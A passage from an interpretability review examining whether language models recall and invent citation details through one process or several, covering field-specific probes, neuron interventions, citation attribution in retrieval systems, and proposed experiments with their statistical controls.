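or 0.4%. The actual figure was 8.0%, about 18 times as high. When Qwen got the authors right, it also got everything else right about 61% of the time (8.0 out of 13.1).

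Errors in the different fields must be linked somehow. The obvious explanation is how well the model has learned the paper as a whole, since it is more likely to get every field right for a famous paper. The order of writing could also contribute, because a wrong title makes the model more likely to get the authors wrong too. Part of the link comes from the definition of an error. If a reference corresponds to no real paper, all its fields count as errors because there is no record for them to match.

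Rao and Callison-Burch found similar links in the search-enabled models they tested. When the year was wrong, the venue was also wrong 87% of the time, and when the venue was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. They attribute this to the model retrieving a different paper. But they found only 14 entries, out of 1,372 with errors, that had three or more fields taken from the wrong source. Missing fields were about ten times as common as substituted ones, so many of the linked errors may come from entries where the model left several fields blank.

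In 65% of the faulty entries, only one or two fields were wrong. So a single field can be wrong even if all the fields in a reference share a chance of being correct.

### A probe for each field

To look for the source of these errors, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of their models. They took each finished reference, put a marker before and after every field, and ran the text through the model again. To train the probe for each field, they collected the hidden states of that field's tokens and labelled each one according to whether the field was correct. They kept all the references on a given topic together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not succeed by memorising a topic.

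Chen and colleagues then tested every probe on every field. Each probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on its own field and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

The probes for the three fields also worked best in different layers. Qwen has 64 layers, and the author probe peaked in layer 46, with an AUROC of 0.935. The title probe was best in the last layer (0.888), while the year probe was best in layer 2 (0.830) and got worse in later layers.

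The separation was weaker in Mistral Small. Each probe again worked well on its own field but transferred noticeably better to the others. How field-specific the signals are therefore depends on the model, and two models are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

### What a probe can read in a finished reference

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model has committed to an error "before any output token is produced". Their probes can't answer that question because they read the hidden states of tokens already in the text, and those states necessarily contain information about the tokens themselves. *PARALLAX* (2026), which examines how test design can inflate detection scores, identifies a similar problem in one detector whose hidden states already encode the text of the answer.

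The year probe worked best after two layers, when a model has processed little more than a token and its surroundings, so the probe was probably reading the digits. If Qwen often wrote 2023 when it had no record of the date, "2023" would be a sign of error whatever process had produced it. This would also fit Niimi's suggestion that models estimate the year from the topic. The author probe could use similar clues, such as very common surnames. Its lowest score was 0.892, in layer 8, so most of its success did not depend on the later layers where it peaked.

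Other research confirms that the text alone can be enough to detect an error, as it was for Naser's classifier of invented citations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect false names, dates and citations in long answers. Probes trained on one model's hidden states also detected errors in text that other models had written. A probe can therefore succeed without reading the process that produced the error.

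If the probes rely on surface clues, their failure to transfer between fields is much less surprising, because a clue in the wording of titles doesn't help in judging a four-digit year. Such clues may even hide a signal that the fields do share.

Suppose that every field has a shared error signal, which is 0.7 standard deviations higher on average when the field is false. Titles also have a clue of their own, with a difference of 1.6 standard deviations. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear probe weights each by the size of its difference. On titles, the difference in the probe's score, measured in standard deviations of that score, is

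(0.7² + 1.6²) / √(0.7² + 1.6²) = 1.75

which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89. On years, the title clue still varies but has nothing to do with errors, so it only adds noise:

0.7² / √(0.7² + 1.6²) = 0.28

The title probe's AUROC on years is now 0.58, within the range that Chen and colleagues found, but a probe that used only the shared signal would score 0.69 on both fields. Near-chance transfer is therefore compatible with a modest shared signal. It is not compatible with a dominant one, because if the shared signal had the difference of 1.6 and the title clue 0.7, the title probe would score 0.85 on years.

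Obeso and colleagues trained a single linear probe on names, dates and citations together, and it reached 0.87 on Llama 3.3 70B. This result is compatible with five separate probes failing to transfer between fields in the same model, because a combined probe can add up several separate clues, each of which matters only for its own kind of token.

### Neurons for each field

Chen and colleagues next searched for individual neurons associated with errors in each field. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output with CETT, which Gao and colleagues had used to find H-neurons, and averaged it over the field's tokens. A sparse classifier selected the useful neurons from Qwen's 1,769,472 feed-forward neurons, and the researchers repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data. They kept a neuron only if it appeared in more than 60% of these selections and was more active when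 the field was wrong.

This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When the researchers shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the test. Repeated selection improves on earlier work by Cavus and colleagues, who found that the choice between similar neurons was almost arbitrary. But consistent selection doesn't make a neuron special. In the medical models that Vankadaru and colleagues studied, a few hundred random neurons detected errors about as well as carefully chosen ones.

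The neurons selected for different fields were in different parts of the network. Two-thirds of the DOI neurons were in the first third of the layers, while 60% of the author neurons were in the middle third. 84% of the year neurons were outside the first third, even though the year probe worked best in layer 2. The position of the selected neurons is evidently a poor guide to where a signal first appears. The search for these neurons also used finished references, so they may respond to the same surface clues as the probes.

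### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

Interventions can test whether the neurons affect what the model writes. Chen and colleagues multiplied the activity of one field's neurons by 0, 0.5, 2 or 4 while Qwen wrote new references. They used ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt, or about 100 references for each setting. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in five trials. The table gives the accuracy of the field whose neurons they changed:

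| Field | Unmodified | Neurons off | Neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Suppression raised accuracy by 6.5 points for titles and 6.2 for authors. It hardly changed accuracy for DOIs and lowered it for years and venues. The title percentages correspond to 74 correct out of 97 before suppression and 82 out of 99 after it. If the references were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.7 points, so the gain is little more than one standard error. References from the same prompt are probably not independent, which makes the result even less certain.

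The comparison with random neurons looks much better, with title accuracy at 82.8% against 59.9%. But most of that difference comes from the random neurons, which lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. Such a large drop is hard to explain, because even 224 neurons are only about one in 7,900, and Tigges and colleagues found that a different Qwen model predicted text almost as well with only a small fraction of its active neurons. Every other intervention except quadrupling the title neurons left title accuracy above 63%.

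A very small change can make a model choose a different word early in a reference and then continue with a different paper. Such changes should raise accuracy about as often as they lower it, unless the unmodified run was lucky. That seems unlikely, because title accuracy stayed close to its original level under many of the other interventions. The random trials may have lowered accuracy because they affected an unusually important neuron or differed in some unreported way. Until someone explains the drop, the unmodified model is the safer comparison.

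Amplification had much larger effects, and all five fields became less accurate. Chen and colleagues report p = 0.031 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats the five fields as five observations. If amplification had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of five negative ones would be

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 = 0.031

With five fields, this one-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.031, and it would have given the same result if every field had lost a tenth of a point. The drop caused by the random neurons also has p = 0.031. Chen and colleagues do not report the same test comparing suppression with the unmodified model. That test gives p = 0.31.

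The fall in title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7% is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the neurons specifically produce false titles. The researchers never amplified random neurons for comparison, and multiplying the activity of any 224 active neurons by four might do similar damage. Accuracy in the other fields also collapsed. With the title neurons' activity quadrupled, Qwen got no author lists right and only 2.4% of DOIs. Nearly all its output was still in the required format, but a model can produce well-formed entries after losing most of its ability to recall papers.

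### Effects on other fields

Many interventions changed accuracy on fields the researchers had not targeted. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy by 6 points, while switching off the year neurons lowered it by 2. Chen and colleagues infer that the fields share only part of their neural basis.

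A shared signal is plausible, but writing order and chance are simpler explanations. If the model writes the title first, any change that improves the title also gives the later fields a better start, even if they depend on completely different neurons. Quadrupling the DOI neurons raised venue accuracy from 41.2% to 52.6%, a larger gain than any field got from suppressing its own neurons. Nobody had predicted this, and it suggests how much results can vary by chance with about 100 references.

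The DOI result is still the most selective of the amplification effects, because only DOIs became less accurate. But if the DOI comes last in each entry, an error there can't cause errors in the other fields of that reference, so the order of the fields could also explain this result. We therefore can't tell from the interventions how much of an internal signal the fields share.

### Citing a document in the prompt

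Other research examines citations to documents in the model's input. In a typical system, a search tool supplies numbered documents and the model writes a report with markers such as "[Source: 1]". Here a false citation points to a real document that doesn't support the claim, so it isn't confabulated.

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) measured the internal activity of two Llama models at the number in each citation marker. The models wrote reports from up to 15 documents. A larger Llama model judged whether the cited document supported each statement, and its judgements agreed substantially with human assessors' judgements. The data contained 208 correct and 93 false citations from the 3B model, and 465 correct and 107 false ones from the 8B model.

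The method uses four scores. Let h be the final hidden state of the citation number and wⱼ its attention weight on token j. In a given layer, attention adds a to the citation number's hidden state, and the feed-forward layer adds f.

- The contextual alignment score is the cosine similarity between h and the sum of wⱼhⱼ over the tokens of the documents. It is high when the citation's hidden state resembles the passages that the model attended to.
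- The beginning-of-sentence attention score is w₁, the attention to the first token of the input. Models often direct spare attention there, and some researchers think this helps to keep information from different tokens from blurring together.
- The parametric force score is ‖f‖, the length of the feed-forward layer's contribution.
- The pathway alignment score is the cosine similarity between a and f. It is negative if they oppose each other.

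For example, if a is (3, 4) and f is (4, 3), the parametric force is 5 and the pathway alignment is 24/25, or 0.96. If f were (−4, 3), the force would still be 5, but the alignment would be 0.

A classifier based on the four scores detected false citations with an AUROC of up to 0.715 in the 3B model and 0.737 in the 8B model. A much simpler measure, how improbable the text was under each model, gave 0.638 and 0.670.

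In both models, correct citations had higher parametric force and more attention to the first token. Earlier work had attributed false statements in such systems to too much reliance on stored knowledge, which researchers associate with the feed-forward layers. Dassen and colleagues argue instead that stored knowledge helps when it confirms what the documents contain. The other two scores were less consistent. Pathway alignment was higher for correct citations in the 3B model. In the 8B model, it was lower with the features used by the best classifier but higher with those used by the other two. The evidence for the proposed change of strategy in larger models is therefore weak.

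The length of f measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the hidden state, but not what it adds. A larger change at a citation number might reflect a stored fact, or just greater certainty about which number to write. Dassen and colleagues didn't intervene on the layers, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Why pointing to a source is not recall

A model citing a supplied document only has to choose one of a few numbers already in its input, and attention can match the claim to the right passage. Recalling a reference requires the model to produce a title and a list of names from what it learned in training, so it could be very good at one task and poor at the other.

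van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced the choice to add a citation in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped internal values between the two runs. They measured the result as

(score after the swap − score with the irrelevant document) / (score with the relevant document − score with the irrelevant document)

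where each score is the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop. A value of 1 means that the swap fully restored the citation.

Much of the effect came from matching names. If the document and the question both mentioned Uganda, early layers marked the second mention as familiar, and later layers used this to make a citation more likely. The state of the answer token was not among the most important influences. When the researchers increased the output of the components involved by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers hardly changed. Evidently, a model can add citations and produce answers through separate, parallel computations.

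A model may answer from memory and then attach a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations in their experiments were attached this way. This is another possible explanation for the stronger feed-forward activity that Dassen and colleagues observed. If the model learned a fact in training, the feed-forward layers may contribute more, and a document is also more likely to support the statement.

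None of this can show whether a model recalls and invents references by the same process. The result about feed-forward layers is only a reason not to treat strong activity in them as a sign of invention.

### What separate signals imply for the four accounts

The field-by-field account predicts field-specific signals, and the large difference between authors and other fields also supports it. But the account needs to allow for a common influence, because Qwen got all five fields right far more often than it would have if the fields were independent. The most defensible version is that each field has its own chance of being correct, and all these chances rise when the model has learned the paper well.

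The single-process account also fits these results. One recall process could run for each field in turn, with plenty of stored information about the title and little about the fourth author, and leave different traces in each field. This explanation is less natural if the field-specific neurons cause errors in their own fields, but the interventions haven't established that they do.

Separate signals are hardest to reconcile with a two-process account that has a single switch, in which the model fails to recall the whole reference and a general process of invention takes over. Such a switch should leave a strong signal common to every field of the reference, and the probes found none in Qwen. They could have missed a modest common signal, and the better transfer in Mistral Small means one may exist there. A two-process account with a separate switch for each field is consistent with both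 results.

The experiments provide little evidence for or against the separate-decision account, because they compared true and false fields that the model had already written. The model could decide to answer before writing the first field, and that decision could apply equally to every field.

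## Which experiments would settle the question?

Four experiments together could come close to settling the question, though no single one would. Researchers could train a model on invented bibliographies, swap internal states between a recalled and an invented reference, look for damage to the model that affects only recall or only invention, and alter the process that determines whether the model answers. They have already done some of this work, but with facts, biographies and other short texts instead of references.

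### What a single explanation needs

To show that one process produces both true and false references, researchers would first have to find components that are necessary and sufficient for both. A component is necessary if blocking it stops the model from writing a particular surname. It is sufficient if copying its activity into another run makes the model write that surname there. The whole network passes both tests trivially, so the set of components must be small and each member must matter. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give this minimality condition as

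F(C without k) > F(C) for every component k in C

where F measures how far the behaviour of a set of components C departs from that of the full model. A good explanation can fail this condition. If two attention heads each supply the surname, removing either one changes nothing, so researchers should also remove components in groups.

An experiment can test whether certain components are necessary for producing a false surname by blocking them and measuring how far the score of the originally chosen name falls. This is a better measure than accuracy, which stays at zero because the model will usually produce another false surname.

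The components must also do the same computation when the model recalls a real citation as when it invents one. An attention head might retrieve the author of a famous paper but only make common surnames more likely for an obscure one.

Finally, if one process produces both real and invented citations, a single measurable quantity must predict which references are correct. The natural candidate is the strength of a reference's stored record relative to the strongest competing record, since some errors seem to come from similar works. Researchers must measure this strength without looking at the model's answer. Otherwise they could attribute every wrong answer to a weak record, and no result could count against the account.

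The model's confidence can't serve as this measure. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model with limited memory that must distinguish random facts from a far larger number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that the most efficient strategy gives every fact the same high confidence, and also gives that confidence to a share q of the falsehoods:

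q = 2⁻ᵇ

Here b is the number of bits of memory the model uses for each fact. With 5 bits, q is 1/32, so about 3% of the falsehoods look exactly as certain as the facts. Guo and Li fine-tuned a model on either 10,000 random numbers or 10,000 ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The resulting models used 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. They judged strings rather than generating them, but the result suggests that a single process could produce some false references with full confidence.

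### What each account predicts

The four accounts make different predictions about the tests. Those of the separate-decision account mostly concern whether the model answers.

| Test | Single-process | Two-process | Separate-decision | Field-by-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vary repetition in training | Each paper's chance of a right answer rises gradually | Papers form two groups, recalled and guessed, and repetition moves them from one to the other | A familiar author makes an answer more likely, even for an unseen paper | Each field has its own curve, even at equal repetition |
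| 2. Swap internal states | The same layers and positions carry true and false names | True and false names come from different places | Some states change whether the model answers, and others change the content | A swap changes one field and leaves the others alone |
| 3. Damage parts of the model | Each part affects the scores in both cases | One intervention affects only recall and another only invention | One intervention affects only answering and another only content | One intervention affects only authors and another only years |
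| 4. Change the decision to answer | Forced answers come from the recall process with weak input | Forced answers about unknown papers come from the invention process | The model answers more or less often, but favours the same names | The model can withhold one field and give the rest |

### Test 1: training on invented bibliographies

*The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that it is hard to estimate how often a real fact appeared in training, even with access to all the data. A researcher could avoid this problem by making up 6,000 papers with randomly chosen authors, titles, years, venues and DOIs, so that no field gives a clue to another. The researcher would then randomly assign 1,000 papers to each of six groups. Each paper in a group would appear in training 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, depending on the group, which adds 341,000 references to the training text.

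The groups should also be equally easy to learn. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) repeated book excerpts between 1 and 128 times and balanced its groups by how predictable the text was to another model.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) carried out much of this design with biographies. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted invented biographies up to 256 times. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched any inserted text, which makes the repetition counts reliable. When a prompt gave most of a biography, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied a missing detail with almost perfect accuracy after only 16 repetitions. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name.

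Wei and colleagues found that the models memorised some details from the same biography differently, including occupations, email addresses and random identifiers, even though the details appeared equally often. Niimi suggests that titles and first authors become reliable early because people mention them more often. Frequency may matter, but Wei and colleagues' finding means it can't be the only reason that fields differ. A long random identifier is also harder to reproduce than a nationality.

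The number of repetitions is an imperfect measure of how strongly a model has stored a text. In the *Hubble* models, the same number of repetitions had less effect when there was more other training text. A model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. Researchers should therefore spread the repetitions evenly and compare models trained on the same amount of text. They should also vary the wording, because the 8B model recalled more from a name alone after training on many paraphrases of a biography than after training on exact copies.

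A rise in average accuracy with repetition would not settle the question, because either one process or two could produce it, as the example with two surnames showed. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) already found that the share of passages a model reproduces rises with the logarithm of the number of times they appear in its training data.

Asking about each paper many times is more informative here than with real papers, because random assignment removes the largest differences in exposure that could make one process look like two. Some invented titles will still resemble others by chance.

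The most informative training study so far, *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), also used biographies. The researchers trained small models, typically with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. The models first learned only how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their accuracy then stalled while they developed attention patterns that connected each detail with a person's name. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns from a model that had passed this stage, the stall disappeared. Once the models began to recall facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in the training data.

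This timing favours the single-process account. Before recall began, a model that met an unfamiliar name assigned probabilities that matched the overall frequencies, which is the best possible guess. A separate guessing process could have kept doing this after recall began, but the new recall process seems to have handled unfamiliar names much as it handled known ones, although with less confidence.

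However, Zucchet and colleagues did not trace these false predictions through the network. They also trained their models on a fixed population, so training did not reward caution about new names, which appear all the time in ordinary text.

An invented bibliography should include unseen papers by familiar authors, to separate recognizing a name from knowing a work. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, made a similar comparison with 155,844 questions and answers about invented people. A classifier used the fine-tuned model's hidden state to predict whether training had covered all, some or none of the facts in a question. It was right for 69.5% to 74.5% of the questions with all or none of their facts covered, but for only about half of the mixed ones. Random guessing would be right for 33%. A reference that combines a familiar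 author with an unfamiliar title might be just as hard to classify.

### Test 2: swapping internal states

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. For references, the test would work as follows:

1. Choose one paper whose first author the model recalls and another for which it invents a name. Give both prompts the same format and length.
2. Run each prompt until just before the surname, and save the hidden states.
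3. Copy one hidden state from the recalled run into the same layer and position of the invented run, and let the later layers finish.
4. Measure how much the recalled surname gains on the invented one.
5. Swap in the opposite direction, then repeat the test for the title, year and venue, keeping the text before each field fixed.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, ran a similar test on short completions. Sampling Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on each of 61 prompts, Akarlar found 27 that led to both correct and false completions. For the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model sometimes wrote Naypyidaw and sometimes Yangon. Akarlar then swapped hidden states between correct and false runs of the same prompt. At the most effective layer for each direction, a state from a false run made a correct run false in 87.5% of trials, but a state from a correct run corrected a false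 one in only 33.3%.

Using the same prompt for both runs is a great advantage, because popularity and format can't differ. But the gap between the two rates is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the published counts, the 27 prompts produced false completions about 55% of the time and correct ones about 32%, so almost any disturbance might have produced a false answer more often than a correct one. Akarlar ran control swaps only for corrections, so we don't know how often an irrelevant state would have made a correct run false.

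The published rates are also unstable, with only 24 trials per setting. They range from 12.5% to 33.3% for what should be the same correction, at layer 20 just after the first token. If the first token already begins the wrong city's name, no later swap can remove it, so a test on references has to make the swap before the first token of the field.

Failed swaps are hard to interpret too. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) describes copying states from correct runs into incorrect ones, one layer at a time. No layer stood out as the place where the right answer could be recovered. The computation may have been spread over many layers, or the method may have missed a specific location. Swapping several neighbouring layers together would help distinguish these possibilities.

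### Why a successful swap can mislead

A swap can change the output without revealing how the model normally works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several reasons. A swap may act through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs, although researchers disagree about how common this is. Later components may also compensate for a change to an earlier one, which makes an important component look unnecessary. The measured effect also includes interactions between components, which grow with the distance between the two states. The states for a famous paper and a nonexistent one may be very far apart, so a sensible first experiment would swap states between papers that appeared, say, 16 and 4 times in training.

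The copied state may also put the later layers in a condition that they never meet in ordinary text, a problem examined in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes a check for this. It calculates the distance of the copied state, a, from the average of normal states, μ, allowing for how those states usually vary, Σ:

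D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The library flags states with a distance above 2 by default. That cutoff would be far too strict for a whole hidden state without rescaling, because normal distances grow with the number of dimensions. If a state has 2,048 dimensions and follows a bell curve, an ordinary distance is about √2048, or 45. Researchers could instead set the cutoff using the distances of ordinary states they had set aside.

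Another safeguard is to vary the source of the copied state. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint that had caused the answer. States from the run with the original hint moved the explanation by 0.194 on the study's measure, and states from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189. Nearly all the effect therefore came from inserting a state from a hinted run, whatever the hint was.

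If swapping internal states transfers a name, a state from the model's run on a third paper should make that paper's author more likely to appear in the output. If states from several papers only make the invented surname less likely, the swaps have disturbed the run without transferring a name.

Swaps are most convincing when combined with other tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes strong evidence for a proposed mechanism as a pattern of results: restoring the relevant states restores the behaviour, removing them destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds for new examples.

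### Test 3: looking for a double dissociation

If recall and invention use different parts of a model, researchers should be able to damage each without harming the other. Psychologists call this a double dissociation. For instance, one patient may be able to write but not read, while another can read but not write. In a language model, one intervention would make true surnames less likely without affecting invented ones, and another would do the reverse.

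Finding only half of this pattern would prove little, because weakly supported names may change under almost any damage. Researchers therefore need to compare interventions of equal severity. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compared comprehension and production in language models by disabling one component at a time, controlled for how much each change altered the next-token probabilities. It also withdrew two of its own measures, one because a term shared by both scores explained the result. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends varying the amount of damage and comparing interventions that reduce general performance equally.

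Another problem is that some pairs of interventions will seem to show a double dissociation by chance, because there are so many to compare. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs. Researchers should choose a pair using one set of references and test it on another. Convincing cases may be rare. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) required an intervention to harm its own target more than other targets, and only one of 300 tests passed.

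Even a reliable double dissociation doesn't prove that the parts are separate. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage produced crossed deficits in a network without separate modules.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) is a modern example. Changing the length of hidden states reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4%, while a change of the same size to their direction reduced it by only 1.6%. The pattern reversed for general text prediction, where changing the direction did up to 42 times more damage, even though direction and length are properties of the same hidden states.

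### How one process can look like two

As a made-up example of how this could happen with references, suppose a model chooses a surname by adding scores from two parts. One part gives the true author's surname a score proportional to the strength of the stored record. The other always gives 2 points to Wang, a common surname.

The model has a strong record of one paper, which adds 6 to the score of the true author, Okafor. Its record of another paper is weak and adds only 0.5 to the score of the true author, Lindqvist. The model therefore recalls Okafor for the first paper and invents Wang for the second. By construction this is a single process, because the model adds the scores from both parts for every paper.

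Counting only the true author and Wang in each case, blocking each part would have these effects:

| Part blocked | Okafor's lead over Wang | Probability of Okafor | Wang's lead over Lindqvist | Probability of Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% | 1.5 | 82% |
| Stored record | −2 | 12% | 2 | 88% |
| Common surname | 6 | 99.8% | −0.5 | 38% |

The probabilities appear to show a perfect double dissociation. Blocking the stored record prevents recall and makes the invented name slightly more likely, while blocking the common surname leaves recall intact and cuts the probability of the invented name by more than half.

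The lead is the correct measure of the effect, and blocking the common surname changes it by 2 in both cases. Okafor's probability hardly changes only because it was already close to 100%.

Now suppose the part favouring Wang is active only when recall fails, as in a two-process model. Blocking it would still change Wang's lead over Lindqvist by 2, but it would not change Okafor's lead. The scores can therefore distinguish one process from two in a case where the probabilities can't. Lan and colleagues similarly warn that using probabilities instead of scores can reverse the ranking of components by importance. In a real network, even a single process would not produce exactly equal changes in the two leads, because later layers rescale the changes and partly compensate for them.

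### Test 4: changing the decision to answer

In the last test, researchers could adjust features like those that affect refusals in Claude and Gemma to change whether the model answers, then check whether the content changes too. A refusal contains no surname to compare, so they should also supply the start of an answer, such as "The first author is", and record the model's scores for possible surnames at that point. If the decision to answer is separate from the choice of surname, strengthening the refusal features should make the model decline more often when no opening is supplied, but should not change the ranking of surnames after the supplied opening.

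Existing evidence is mixed. Qwen still gave most of its correct answers when Kazei pushed it away from refusal, but in Gemma the feature for unknown names also affected recall. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse more often, but training is less suitable for this test because it could alter recall itself.

A researcher could use the invented bibliographies for a more precise test by giving the model the title and author of a paper that never appeared in training and asking for its journal. Because the journals are random, accuracy should be at chance whoever the author is. If the model answers more readily for familiar authors, familiarity has affected its decision to answer without making the answer more accurate. Wrong answers that name a journal the author often published in suggest a misleading association, while those that name a journal common across the whole bibliography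 suggest a general guess.

### Controls for all four tests

True and false references differ in more than accuracy, so researchers should match them for format, output entropy, and how often the paper and its authors appeared in training. Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible outputs.

Matching for entropy could remove part of what the accounts disagree about. Under the single-process account, many invented references should have weak records and uncertain names, so researchers should report results with and without matching. If a difference disappears after matching, the strength of the records or the model's confidence may explain it, but if it remains, the case for separate processes is stronger. The matched invented references will mostly be unusually confident errors, so the result may not apply to other invented references.

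Studies of individual neurons need two comparison groups: random neurons from the same layers, and unselected neurons whose activity closely follows that of the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues proposed the second control but did not run it. If the second group works as well as the selected neurons, the selected neurons have no special role.

A random direction may also be too easy a comparison to beat. In Llama 3.2 3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the hidden states that encoded the hint and had a small effect on the explanation, though a larger one than a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. Researchers could run the same test on references by shuffling the true and false labels and refitting the direction.

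The size of each intervention also matters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the tested direction passed Eftekharizadeh's criterion in one kind of intervention, but it changed the hidden state about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other. Size alone could therefore explain the result.

Researchers also need to record hidden states before the model writes each field of a reference, because a finished reference already contains the errors. They should fix the layers, measures and cutoffs before seeing the final results. In one Llama model, an effect was positive in the data used to make design choices but indistinguishable from zero in the final test.

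Every result needs repeating in several models and for each field, and it would help if research groups used the same references and measures. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found both partly correct, but the first two could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

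### When finding no difference counts as evidence

The single-process account predicts that some differences will be absent, but a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. In the example with Okafor and Wang, blocking the common surname changes both leads by 2 if there is one process. If there are two, the changes differ by 2. Suppose researchers test 50 papers of each kind and find a difference of 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.3. This result is not statistically significant, but the true difference could still be as large as 1.3.

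Before the experiment, researchers should choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would still treat as negligible. With a margin of 0.5, they could conclude that there is practically no difference only if the whole confidence interval lay between −0.5 and 0.5. An interval from −0.05 to 0.45 would qualify. It is 4.4 times narrower than the first interval, and because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, getting it would take about 19 times as many papers, or roughly 970 of each kind. The proposed bibliography has 1,000 papers at each repetition count, which would be just enough if nearly all of them were usable.

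Eftekharizadeh used a similar margin to check that control interventions had almost no effect. The confidence intervals for their effects had to stay between −10% and +10% of the effect of changing the hint itself.

A narrow interval is still not enough if the method could not have detected a difference. A positive control checks this by applying the method to a case with a known effect. In one check, Eftekharizadeh found that 24 of a model's 476 components accounted for 91% of a hint's influence on its answer. The procedure can therefore find a large effect, but it may miss a small one, so Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as showing only that an effect is "not established" for the components and measures tested.

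The best positive control might be a small model built with two processes. Researchers could add a component that supplies common surnames only for papers outside the training data, then run all four tests on that model. If the tests missed the added component, their failure to find a separate invention process in an ordinary model would be very weak evidence that none exists.
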